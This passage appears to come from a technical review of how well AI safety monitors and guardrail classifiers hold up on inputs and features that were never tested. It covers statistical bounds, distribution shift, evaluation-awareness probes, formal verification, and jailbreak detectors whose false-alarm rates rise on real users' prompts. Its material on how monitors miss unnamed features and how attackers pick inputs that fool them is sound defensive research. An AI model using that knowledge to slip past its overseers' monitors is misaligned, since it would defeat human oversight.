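The choice of representation may matter too. In the main experiment, the auditor used a representation from a separate network trained to compress and reconstruct faces. When it used one of the last two layers of the audited classifier instead, the final error rate for dark-skinned women was 13.6% or 17.0%, depending on the layer. The researchers suggest that the classifier had discarded information, such as skin colour, that would have helped the auditor. The evidence is weak, because the group had only about 90 women and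 the differences from the main experiment amount to one and four photographs. But the concern is reasonable, since a feature can affect a guardrail's score and still be hard to recognise from the guardrail's last layer. A developer would therefore do well to try an auditor that uses an independent embedding of the text.

The auditor can also help name the feature. In the first round, the highest-scoring faces were all women, and the lowest-scoring were men in suits. In the second round, after one correction, the highest-scoring faces were all dark-skinned women. As with the probes trained on false alarms, a developer could use the highest-scoring texts to come up with a name for the feature, then test it with matched edits.

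## Judging untested features from the tested ones

A monitor's error rate limits how often it can flag inputs with an unnamed feature, but not how strongly it responds to that feature. To estimate that strength, a developer can treat the tested features as a sample from a larger population of features, as a pollster treats a thousand voters as a sample of the electorate. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the tested features were chosen.

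### The largest response so far

Suppose a developer measures a monitor's cross-sensitivity to nine features and then to a tenth. Suppose also that the ten are exchangeable, which means that every order in which they could have come up was equally likely. Each feature then has the same chance of producing the largest response, so the tenth has at most a 10% chance of exceeding the other nine. After m tested features, the bound is

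P(next response exceeds the largest so far) ≤ 1/(m + 1)

After nineteen features it is 5%. The bound doesn't depend on how the responses are distributed, and nobody has to name the next feature.

*Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) extends this argument to whole data sets from different environments, such as readings from different electrodes in a brain. The same method could set a monitor's threshold. For each of nine features, the developer collects benign inputs that have the feature and finds the lowest threshold at which the monitor flags at most 1% of them. The developer then uses the highest of the nine thresholds. If a tenth feature and its inputs are exchangeable with the others, there is at least a 90% chance that the monitor will flag at most 1% of those inputs too. However, the monitor misses more target cases at a higher threshold.

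The 1/(m + 1) bound applies to a single new feature, but a monitor in use will be exposed to many. The probability that at least one of r new features produces a larger response than all m tested ones can be as high as r/(m + r). With nine tested and nine new features, it can reach 50%. Keeping it to 5% for ten new features would take 190 tested ones. The bound also doesn't limit how far a new response might exceed the old ones.

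The 10% is an average over all the sets of nine features that the developer might have drawn. An unlucky draw could contain only weak features. To be 95% confident about the particular set tested, the developer can use the formula for a test with no false alarms. After nine features, up to 1 − 0.05^(1/9), or 28%, of the population could produce a larger response than any yet measured. The developer would need to test 59 features to lower that bound to 5%.

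### Why hand-picked features break the assumption

Researchers often start with the features they suspect most instead of choosing at random. If their suspicions are right, the tested features affect the monitor more than the rest do, and the bound is too pessimistic. But researchers also prefer features that are easy to edit, such as a fixed phrase, over personas and topics, which may affect a monitor more. If they do, the bound is too optimistic. The developer usually can't tell which effect is larger.

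Testing one family of features mostly gives information about that family. The nine style wrappers used to test safety judges might be exchangeable with a tenth wrapper by the same researchers, but there is little reason to think they are exchangeable with a change of topic or language. Attackers break the exchangeability assumption altogether, because they choose features that fool the monitor.

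Tested features also stop representing the untested ones once a developer repairs the monitor's responses to them. If a developer finds a strong response to pirate speech and adds pirate speech to the training data, that response will shrink, but the response to an untested feature may not. Duchi and colleagues avoid this problem in one of their methods by using some environments to fit the model and others to set the bound. A developer could likewise reserve some features for the final test and never use them for repairs.

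A more direct remedy is to list candidate features before testing any, then test a random sample. UNMASK's search produced 172 distinct patterns in one data set. Testing 19 of them chosen at random would give a valid 5% bound for another random pattern from the same list, but no guarantee about features that the search couldn't express.

### Generalizability theory

The exchangeability bound uses only the largest response, whereas generalizability theory uses the variation among all the tested conditions. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed the theory for psychological tests in 1972. For example, a pupil's essay mark depends on the pupil, the question and the examiner. The pupil is the *object of measurement*, and the questions and examiners are *facets*, meaning conditions that could have been different. The theory estimates how much each contributes to the variance in the marks, and uses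 those estimates to predict how much the ranking of pupils would change with other questions and examiners.

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, applies this to probes for evaluation awareness, the same kind of probe that Devbunova found was responding to benchmark format. To build one, researchers average a model's activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, then subtract the average on prompts that describe ordinary deployment. The result is a direction in the activations. The model's score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| that this direction reaches at any layer when used to separate 400 other texts labelled as testing or deployment.

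Noël wrote six evaluation framings and six deployment framings and combined them into 36 pairs, always with identical task text. The main analysis used four sizes of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The scores below all use the same evaluation framing, which describes a trial monitored by an oversight team.

| Deployment framing | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of size |
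|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Service answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first framing would conclude that larger models are more aware of being evaluated, while one using the last would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. Two earlier studies had reported trends in opposite directions.

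Correlations over four points vary a lot by chance, and Noël calculates that random slopes would produce both signs under every evaluation framing 83% of the time. It is better to test whether each slope can be reproduced. When Noël split the 400 texts in half, the slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.776, which corresponds to about 0.87 for the full set. The slopes therefore don't come from the choice of texts. But both halves used the same four models, so this can't show that a slope would continue in models of other sizes.

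### The variance components

The score of a model with one prompt pair and one block of test items is a sum of several effects:

score = average + model + prompt + item + (model × prompt) + (model × item) + the remaining interactions and noise

The prompt effect raises or lowers every model's score equally, so it doesn't matter when comparing models. The model × prompt effect does matter, because it means that different prompts put the models in different orders. If σ²_m is the variance of the model effect, and the other variances have matching labels, the reliability of a comparison with k prompts and n blocks of items is

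reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mp/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_rest/(kn))

A value of 1 means that the differences between models would stay the same with new prompts and items, and 0 means that the measured differences carry no information about the models.

The model effect accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. With one prompt pair, the usual practice, reliability was 0.018. Adding items without limit removes the last two terms but not σ²_mp, so reliability rises only to 0.021. The limit is this low because the model × prompt variance is more than 45 times the variance between models. Adding prompts without limit removes σ²_mp and raises reliability to 0.541. This is still below the conventional standard of 0.80 because the four models barely differed once Noël averaged over prompts. If models differ as much as the published scores suggest, about nine prompts would be enough to reach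 0.80.

The directions also depend on the prompts used to build them. Two directions built with the same prompts but separate halves of the task texts had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 when the prompts differed. Noël measured this on ten models from four families, so the finding is better supported than the reliability figures.

A developer can also easily overcount tested conditions. The 36 pairs combine only twelve framings, so they aren't 36 independent draws. Treating them as independent gives a reliability of 0.629 for the full design, while the correct analysis gives 0.257. A developer who combines six tones with six formats has the same problem.

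### A direction without content

Noël also tested how high a meaningless direction would score. One of the earlier studies had built its direction from 204 pairs of prompts. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activations for the two prompts in pair i, the direction is the average of the differences aᵢ − bᵢ. The control flips the sign of each difference at random:

d = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ), where each sᵢ is +1 or −1

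The control keeps the same activations but removes the distinction between the two kinds of prompt. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, the average control score was between 70% and 116% of the published score. With one format, only one model's published score was more than two standard deviations above the control. With the other format, two different models exceeded that threshold, so no model did with both.

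Meaningless directions can score well partly because the method takes the best layer and ignores the sign. The test texts also differ greatly in wording. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, so many directions will pick up some of the difference. Such a probe is therefore best compared with the control's score, as a matched edit is with a placebo edit.

### How far Noël's results extend

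The main reliability figures depend on the variance between just four models. Even under ideal conditions, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from four values runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. Noël later repeated the analysis on two more model families:

| Family | Sizes tested | Model's share of variance | Positive correlations | Model × prompt variance relative to model × item |
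|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 4 | 0.8% | 58% | 13.4 times |
| Qwen3 | 6 | 3.2% | 67% | 7.7 times |
| OLMo-2 | 4 | 13.1% | 83% | 2.1 times |

In all three, the prompts mattered more than the items, and the correlation was sometimes positive and sometimes negative. The 0.8% figure clearly doesn't carry over. On OLMo-2, the trend had the same direction for most prompts.

Noël acknowledges that the framings were designed, not sampled from what researchers write, so the size of the prompt effect is specific to this design. Noël defends the design by noting that both published correlations fall within the range of the 36 pairs, but this is weak support because that range covers nearly every possible correlation.

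### From prompts to interfering features

A developer could use the same method to compare monitors, replacing the models with monitors and the prompts with interfering features. If the monitor × feature variance were large, the monitor with the lowest cross-sensitivity on the tested features might not have the lowest on untested ones.

The variation among the tested features also gives a rough upper limit for the next feature's response. Suppose nine responses average 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.05. If responses follow a normal distribution, the next one will be below about 0.20 with 95% probability. Exchangeability alone can't give a 95% bound from nine features, so the extra confidence comes entirely from assuming a normal distribution. That assumption is risky for monitors, because a few features may produce far larger responses than the rest, as some style wrappers did with some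 safety judges.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies generalizability theory to safety judges. Three judges graded 141 replies to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, and judges' disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. This is compatible with Noël's results, because Messing's rewordings had to keep the same task and grading rules, while Noël's framings described quite different situations.

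Messing treats the judges as a fixed set because researchers usually choose judges deliberately and don't want to generalise to a population of them. The same reasoning applies to features chosen because somebody suspected them. A developer can report the results for those features, but needs a further argument to extend the results to untested features.

Repeating a test under the same conditions can't replace varying the conditions. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) points out that when an operator commits to one wording of the grading instructions, regrading the same replies with that wording can't reveal its effect. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) finds that benchmarks scored by a language model contain some error that more test items can't reduce. None of these studies treats interfering features as the sampled facet, so there are no estimates of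 how well a monitor's response to one set of features predicts its response to another.

### Benchmarking against the strongest known feature

Another approach is to assume that an unknown feature is at most k times as strong as the strongest known one, and check whether the monitor would still work. This approach, called *benchmarking*, comes from observational studies, in which researchers estimate a treatment's effect without assigning it at random. If patients who have an operation live longer, the operation may have helped them, or surgeons may have chosen healthier patients. In the second case, health is a *confounder*, something that affects both the treatment and the outcome. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they have recorded, but there may be others they didn't record.

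In *Nonparametric Sensitivity Analysis for Unobserved Confounding with Survival Outcomes*, Hu and Westling (2025) describe the method for a study of neck surgery in patients with a salivary gland cancer. They first calculate a *robustness value*, which is how strongly a hidden confounder would have to predict both treatment and survival to explain away the apparent effect. They then leave out recorded confounders, such as tumour stage, and measure how much predictive power drops. If a hidden confounder would have to be far stronger than any recorded one, the effect is easier to believe.

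Suppose a monitor gives typical benign inputs a score of 0.3, its alarm threshold is 0.7, and the strongest known feature raises the score by 0.15. To set off an alarm on a typical input, an unknown feature would have to raise the score by 0.4, about 2.7 times as much as the strongest known one. The developer then has to judge whether a feature that strong is plausible.

Past discoveries can help with that judgement. In UNMASK's tests on sentence pairs, word overlap had the largest effect, followed by length and then negation. A developer who knew about length and negation but not overlap would have needed a k of at least 1.35, or 1.9 if they knew only about negation. Three features on one classifier are far too few to justify a general value of k, but a developer could repeat the calculation with more features.

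*Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) shows that benchmarking can fail. Microsoft switched on a new Windows feature for a random group of devices and let other users turn it on themselves. The random group gave the true effect, a 43% fall in the probability of the targeted outcome. The best estimate from the self-selected users, after adjusting for recorded confounders, was a 54% fall.

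Young and Dillon then tested this estimate as if they didn't know the true effect. They used the limit

bias ≤ |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

Here C_Y measures how much a hidden confounder would improve predictions of the outcome, C_D does the same for the treatment, ρ is the correlation between the confounder's two effects, and S is a scale factor calculated from the data. The benchmark was total device usage, the strongest recorded confounder for a second, more general measure of performance. A hidden confounder of that strength would have moved the 54% estimate by only about one percentage point, and even one twice as strong would have fallen far short of removing the effect. The estimate's actual error was about ten times the one point allowed for, even though this check had made the estimate look robust.

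The same check gave the opposite error for the general measure. The adjusted estimate there matched the experiment, but the effect was so small that a modest hidden confounder could have accounted for it. The check therefore made the correct estimate look fragile and the biased one look safe. It did correctly indicate that the feature had a large effect in the direction of the biased estimate.

The benchmark was too weak because the recorded confounders hardly predicted the targeted outcome. Young and Dillon suspect that Microsoft's standard list of device and user characteristics left out whatever drove that outcome. A developer who tests a monitor only on a standard list of features could make the same mistake. Neither of these studies concerns AI monitors, and none of the work on monitors described so far uses benchmarking, so it is unknown how well benchmarking works for them.

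### Why data alone can't give an upper bound

*The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2025) proves that researchers cannot estimate the equivalent of the assumed k for hidden confounding, even when they also have data from a randomised trial. The trial can show that the confounding is at least a certain size. But any method whose 95% confidence interval is valid for every possible distribution must, with at least 95% probability, set the upper end of that interval to the largest value allowed, which makes the upper limit uninformative.

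The proof starts with any case in which the observational estimate is nearly right for everyone, then adds a narrow spike of error that makes the estimate badly wrong for a tiny group of people. If the group is small enough, a finite data set will almost never reveal the difference, so no method can reliably approve the first case and reject the second.

The theorem is about treatment effects, but the same argument applies to monitors. One monitor could have no spurious responses, and a second could be identical except that it gives the maximum score to benign inputs with a feature found in one input per million. In 99% of random samples of 10,000 benign inputs, the two monitors would produce identical results. Any procedure that certified the first monitor in 95% of samples would therefore also certify the second in at least 94%.

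The impossibility result is consistent with both bounds because it concerns the worst response to any input, however rare. The FPR/α bound allows a false-positive rate of 100% in a group that small, and the 1/(m + 1) bound limits the probability of a larger response, not its size.

An upper bound is possible if the error can't change abruptly between similar cases, because this rules out narrow spikes. Fawkes and colleagues develop a method that assumes this kind of smoothness. Even in a simulation that satisfied the assumption, the method's ordinary 95% intervals contained the true effect only 78.5% of the time. For a text monitor, smoothness would mean that similar inputs get similar scores. That assumption is hard to defend for a detector such as ProtectAIv2, whose verdict often depended on a few trigger words.

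## Bounds that use data or assumptions about the new setting

Test data from one setting can't bound a monitor's worst response in another. But a developer who moves a monitor to a new product, language or group of customers can often collect inputs from the new setting, even if nobody has labelled them. How much the developer can learn from those inputs depends on what has changed.

### Three kinds of change

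In *label shift*, harmful inputs become more or less common, but harmful and benign inputs each look the same as before. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but each input keeps its correct label, as when a chemical company becomes a customer and sends more questions about chemistry. In *concept shift*, the correct label for the same input changes. For example, instructions for exploiting a software flaw are dangerous until users install the fix and mostly harmless afterwards.

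| Change | What stays the same | Effect on FPR | What unlabelled inputs can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift | What harmful and benign inputs each look like | None | The new mix, if nothing else has changed |
| Covariate shift | The correct label of each input | Can rise or fall | The change in inputs |
| Concept shift | The inputs | Can rise or fall | Nothing |

Label shift changes the share of alarms that are correct, but not the FPR or TPR, because each of those is a rate within one class. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that a model's outputs are enough to detect label shift, provided that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose a monitor has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and flags 2% of the new traffic. The harmful share of the new traffic is then (2% − 1%)/(90% − 1%), or about 1.1%.

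The same flag rate could also occur if harmful inputs are still negligible but the benign inputs have changed, doubling the FPR to 2%. The developer can't tell from the flag rate which explanation is right, and knowing the full distribution of inputs may not help. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same labelled old data and unlabelled new data can imply one error rate under label shift and another under covariate shift, so no method can choose between them without an assumption about which shift occurred.

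Concept shift doesn't change the inputs, so the monitor's scores don't change either. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives an example in which even each feature's contribution to a model's output stays the same. Detecting such a change requires new labels.

### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, a developer can estimate error rates in the new setting from old labelled data by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common. Suppose a monitor flags 5.5% of benign chemistry questions and 0.5% of other benign inputs. Chemistry made up a tenth of the old benign data, so the overall FPR was 1%. If it will make up half of the new traffic, each old chemistry question gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each other input a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted FPR is 3%.

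A few heavily weighted examples dominate the estimate, so it is less precise than an unweighted estimate from the same number of inputs. The effective sample size, usually computed as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 360 for 1,000 old inputs with these weights.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which studies the calibration of language-model judges, gives two conditions for this kind of reweighting. The chance of each label for a given input must stay the same, and the old data must cover every kind of input that occurs in the new setting, because no weight can make up for a topic missing from the old data. The paper also does not infer concept shift from the failure of one reweighting method, since the weights may be wrong.

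Like the worst-group estimates, weights based on chosen attributes miss any feature that those attributes don't reflect. *CORA* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents that operate phone apps, has this limitation because it weights each calibration example by how common its app is in recent unlabelled use, relative to the calibration set. The paper calls this a conservative extension and doesn't claim that it restores the exact guarantee.

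A developer can avoid choosing attributes by training a classifier to tell new inputs from old ones. If the two samples are the same size and the classifier gives an input a probability p of being new, the input's weight is p/(1 − p). The weight can reflect a feature nobody has named, but only if the classifier has learned to recognise it.

### What reweighting can and cannot repair

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting under label shift and concept shift in systems that act only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. *Precision* here is the share of the system's actions that are correct, and *coverage* is the share of cases in which it acts. The default precision target was 90%.

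In the shift experiments, five models sorted users' requests by intent, and some requests matched none of the known intents. The researchers created label shift by raising the share of these out-of-scope requests from 6.25% in the original evaluation data to 30%. They created concept shift by keeping the requests the same and turning some of the models' confident correct answers into errors.

| Change | Response | Precision | Coverage |
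|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | Keep the old thresholds | 75.3% | – |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with the true proportions | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% out of scope | Reweight with estimated proportions | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% concept shift | Recalibrate on new labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% concept shift | Recalibrate on new labels | – | 0% |

Reweighting corrected for label shift when the researchers supplied the true proportions, but the system then acted on fewer than half of the requests. When they estimated the proportions from unlabelled data, the system acted on more requests but reached only 86.7%, below the 90% target. The second result is more realistic, because a developer would normally have to use estimates.

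Reweighting had no effect under concept shift, because the inputs were as common as before and every weight was therefore 1. New labels restored precision after the smaller change, again with about half the coverage. After the larger change, the procedure could no longer certify any threshold, so the system abstained every time. If a tenth of the confident answers are wrong, precision is about 90%, and the procedure is unlikely to be able to show that it is higher.

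### A critic that disagrees on new inputs

Reweighting gives an estimate of the new error rate, and that estimate could be too low. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) instead derive an upper bound from labelled old data, unlabelled new data and a second classifier, which they call a critic.

Let h be the monitor and y* the correct labels. Write ε_old(h, g) for the share of old inputs on which h and some other labelling g disagree, and ε_new(h, g) for the same share among new inputs. The monitor's error rate is its disagreement with the correct labels, so

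ε_new(h, y*) = ε_old(h, y*) + [ε_new(h, y*) − ε_old(h, y*)]

The bracketed term is the *disagreement discrepancy* between the monitor and the correct labels. The developer can't compute it because the new inputs have no labels. But the developer can compute the discrepancy between the monitor and a critic c, another classifier, because both can run on unlabelled inputs. To make this discrepancy as large as possible, the developer trains the critic to agree with the monitor on the old data and disagree with it on the new data.

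The bound assumes that the correct labels produce no larger gap than the critic does:

ε_new(h, y*) − ε_old(h, y*) ≤ ε_new(h, c) − ε_old(h, c)

Substituting this into the first equation gives

new error ≤ old error + the critic's gap

Suppose a monitor is wrong on 3% of old inputs, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old inputs and 9% of new ones. Disagreement rises by 7 points, so the monitor's error rate on new inputs is at most 3% + 7% = 10%, before allowing for sampling error.

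With n_old and n_new held-out inputs, an old input can change the estimate by up to 2/n_old and a new one by up to 1/n_new. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, then gives a margin of

√( (n_old + 4n_new) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_old · n_new) )

where δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 10,000 inputs of each kind and δ = 0.05, the margin is 2.7 percentage points. The limit in the example becomes 12.7%.

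### Is the critic pessimistic enough?

Rosenfeld and Garg defend the assumption by arguing that nobody chose the correct labels to make the monitor fail, whereas the critic is trained to choose labels that do. The critic also has to be simple, because a sufficiently flexible one could detect which inputs are new and reverse every verdict on them, making the bound close to 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore use linear critics, which take as input either the classifier's internal features or its final output scores.

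In tests on 11 image data sets with ordinary training methods, the bound held in every case with internal features and in 98.9% of cases with output scores. Four earlier methods that estimate the error without trying to bound it gave a figure at least as high as the true error in only 12 to 30% of cases. But the bound was loose. It differed from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points with internal features and 15 with output scores.

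The bound was much less reliable for classifiers trained to make old and new inputs hard to tell apart. With output scores, it held in only 75% of those cases. Such training also makes it hard for a critic to behave differently on new inputs, so the critic's gap can be small even when the real one is large.

Output scores are probably a poor choice of input to the critic for most safety monitors too. A monitor that only flags or passes inputs has in effect one score, and a linear critic that uses one score can do little except apply a different threshold. For instance, it couldn't disagree with the monitor only on role-play, whereas a critic that uses the activations or an independent embedding could if these represent role-play.

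The method doesn't cover concept shift. If the inputs are the same in both settings, every critic's gap is zero apart from sampling error, so the bound equals the old error rate even if the correct labels have changed. *ODD* (2025) derives a more general bound with a term for changes in the correct labels. That term is zero if the labels follow the same rule in both settings. Otherwise, the developer needs new labels to calculate it.

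### A training loss that makes the bound too small

The bound also fails if training doesn't find the most pessimistic critic. A count of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training can't maximise it directly, and developers have to minimise a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimising Rosenfeld and Garg's surrogate can produce the wrong critic when there are more than two classes, even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model.

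To make the gap as large as possible, the critic should disagree with the monitor wherever an input is more common in the new data than in the old. With K classes, the surrogate makes it agree instead on inputs for which

K/(2K − 2) < (frequency in old data)/(frequency in new data) < 1

For a guardrail with ten categories of content, the lower limit is 0.56. An input that is 0.8 times as common in the old data as in the new should therefore increase the gap, but the surrogate discards it. The resulting bound is too small and may be below the true error.

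Marchant and colleagues propose a surrogate without this fault, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the critic assigns to the monitor's verdict. Across 130 combinations of data and model, it found the largest gap almost 80% of the time. But when they set a low permitted failure rate, the bounds from both surrogates failed more often than that.

With two classes, the lower limit in the formula is 1, so no inputs fall in the range and the two surrogates are equivalent. An ordinary monitor, which either flags or passes an input, therefore doesn't have this problem, although its critic could still fall short because of limited data or imperfect training. Attackers are a more serious problem because they choose inputs that make the monitor wrong, which undermines the main reason for thinking the critic is more pessimistic than the truth.

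### A simpler limit on the FPR

To apply the disagreement bound to an FPR, a developer needs an upper limit π on the share of new inputs that are harmful. False alarms are part of the total error, so if B is the bound on the total,

FPR ≤ B / (1 − π)

The sampling margin is a problem at the rates developers aim for. Reducing it to 0.1 percentage points would take about 7.5 million old and 7.5 million new inputs.

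Counting alarms gives a better limit with less work. Every false alarm is an alarm, so

FPR ≤ (share of new inputs flagged) / (1 − π)

If a monitor flags 1.2% of new inputs and at most 10% of all new inputs are harmful, its FPR is at most about 1.3%, apart from sampling error. This bound holds under all three kinds of change and doesn't require a critic, so it is useful to know what share of real users' prompts a monitor flags.

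When nearly all inputs are benign, the disagreement bound can't be much lower than the monitor's flag rate in the new setting. A critic that never raises an alarm disagrees with the monitor on exactly the inputs the monitor flags, so its gap is the new flag rate minus the old one. The bound adds the gap to the old error, which is almost entirely false alarms and so roughly equals the old flag rate. For this critic, the sum is roughly the new flag rate, and the most pessimistic critic gives a bound at least as high.

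The critic is more useful when many of the new inputs are harmful, as in an unlabelled collection of attack prompts in another language. The number of alarms doesn't show how many attacks the monitor missed, but the disagreement bound puts an upper limit on misses and false alarms combined.

### Formal verification of guardrail classifiers

Formal verification proves that a program behaves correctly for every input in a specified set. It could help developers with features nobody has named, but the set is hard to specify. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) verify guardrail classifiers over regions of activations because they know of no practical way to define a region of texts with similar meanings.

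They trained three toxicity classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each turns a text into an activation vector x and then computes the score σ(w·x + b), as a linear probe does. The researchers recorded the vectors for 10,000 known toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ in each dimension. The lowest possible value of w·x + b in the box is

Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

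If σ of this value is above the alarm threshold, the classifier flags every point in the box. The proof is exact and takes one pass through the dimensions.

A box can fail even when every text used to build it passes. Suppose two toxic texts have the vectors (3, 1) and (5, 3), the weights are (1, −1) and b is 0. Both texts score 2 before σ is applied, but the corner of the box at (3, 3) scores 0. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the data. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the line segment between the two points, and every point on it scores 2.

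Kezins and colleagues could not certify any of the boxes for any of the three classifiers, at either alarm threshold, whether they used one large box or several smaller ones. A failed certificate shows only that some point in the box scores too low, and many points in a large box may not correspond to any text. However, the researchers tested for this and found that the boxes' shape alone did not explain the failures.

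They also calculated a weaker, probabilistic certificate. They modelled the toxic activations as one or more bell-shaped clusters and computed what share of that distribution the classifier would flag. The false-positive rates below follow from their reported results on 100 benign texts. The lower threshold caught all 100 toxic texts in the same test.

| Classifier | AUROC | Certified share, standard threshold | FPR | Certified share, lower threshold | FPR |
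|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.82 | 90% | 25% | 98% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.99 | 80% | 3% | 80% | 3% |
| BERT | 0.96 | 55% | 6% | 100% | 59% |

BERT reached a 100% certificate only at a threshold that flagged 59 of the 100 benign texts. The classifier with the worst AUROC had the highest certified share at the standard threshold. The certificate depends on both the classifier and how well the clusters describe the activations, so it isn't a reliable way to rank classifiers.

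Both certificates cover only the classifier's last step, and only for activations like those of the texts used to build the region. They don't cover the much larger part of the model that turns text into activations, where an unfamiliar tone or format would have its effect. To certify that there are no false alarms, a developer could build a box from the activations of benign texts and calculate the highest score in it. But the certificate wouldn't apply to a benign text if a new feature moved its activation outside the box.

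### Labelling a random sample of live traffic

A labeled random sample of live traffic reflects whatever has changed, including the meaning of the inputs, so a bound based on it needs no assumption about the kind of change. The bound does require the sample to be random and the labels to be correct.

Electricity grid operators, for example, need to know whether the failure of any one line would overload another. Simulating every failure in full is slow, so they use a quick approximation to decide which ones to skip. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) adds an audit to each decision. The method runs the full simulation on a random sample of failures and uses the results to determine how many of the rest operators can safely skip.

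The test allowed overloads in at most 15% of the skipped cases. After a change in how the grid was run, 67.1% of the cases skipped using a threshold set on historical data had overloads. With the audit, 1.1% of skipped cases had overloads, but the method had to simulate 47% of all cases in full. If the approximation gets worse, the audited method runs more simulations and the guarantee still holds.

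For a safety monitor, human review would replace the full simulation. If the reviewers find no errors, about 300 labels are enough for a 1% limit with 95% confidence, as in any clean test. A monitor with any false alarms needs more, and the number depends heavily on how close its true rate is to the limit. Priye and colleagues give an exact formula for the chance that a sample of a given size will earn a certificate. Applied to a 1% limit on the FPR, it gives roughly these sample sizes for an 80% chance of success:

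| True FPR | Benign live inputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,900 |
| 0.9% | 60,000 |

Reviewers can skip most of this work if harmful inputs are rare. An unflagged input can't be a false alarm, so they need to read only the flagged ones, about ten in a sample of 1,900 at an FPR of 0.5%. The sample still gives little information about small groups, as the FPR/α bound shows.

Auditing missed detections takes much more work, because reviewers have to read inputs that the monitor passed. Reading 300 of these and finding nothing harmful would put an upper bound of 1% on the harmful share of passed traffic. But if only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raised an alarm would usually pass this test too. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 labeled inputs, none of them harmful.

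Rare changes therefore take a long time to detect. Suppose a new slang term causes a monitor to miss harmful requests that make up one in 10,000 requests. A team that labels 1,000 random requests a day would wait ten days, on average, to see the first one. In Priye and colleagues' experiments, an audit that labelled 5% of traffic had an 11.3% chance of detecting a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes. If those probes were requests, about 100 of them had labels.

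A team can shorten the wait by labelling high-scoring inputs more often, as long as every input has a known chance of selection and the team weights the labels to compensate. This helps least with harmful inputs that score low because they lack a feature the monitor relies on.

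## How error rates have carried over from one setting to another

Developers often have to choose a threshold before they have labelled traffic from the new setting, so they rely on error rates from an older one. Researchers have tested whether such rates carry over by setting a threshold, or training a detector, on one kind of data and trying it on another. Some error rates hardly changed, while others rose from about 1% to over 80%.

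### Thresholds set on curated prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four jailbreak detectors that use a model's internal computations and one that uses only the text. MTK compares a prompt's activations at each layer with those of stored benign and malicious examples. GradSafe compares the weight changes that training on the prompt would cause with those that known safe and unsafe prompts would cause. HiddenDetect checks for activations related to refusal, and the fourth internal detector is a linear probe. The text detector measures perplexity, which is how improbable the wording is under a language model.

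The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 benign prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied it to 500 benign prompts that real users had written, from a collection called ToxicChat. The table shows the share flagged on each of four small open models:

| Detector | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
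| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

The FPR was above 5% in 19 of the 20 cases. A threshold based on 200 prompts is imprecise, but chance alone would seldom raise the FPR above about 9%, and 16 of the 20 rates were higher. On WildChat, the second collection of real users' prompts, the FPR was also above 5% in 19 of 20 cases.

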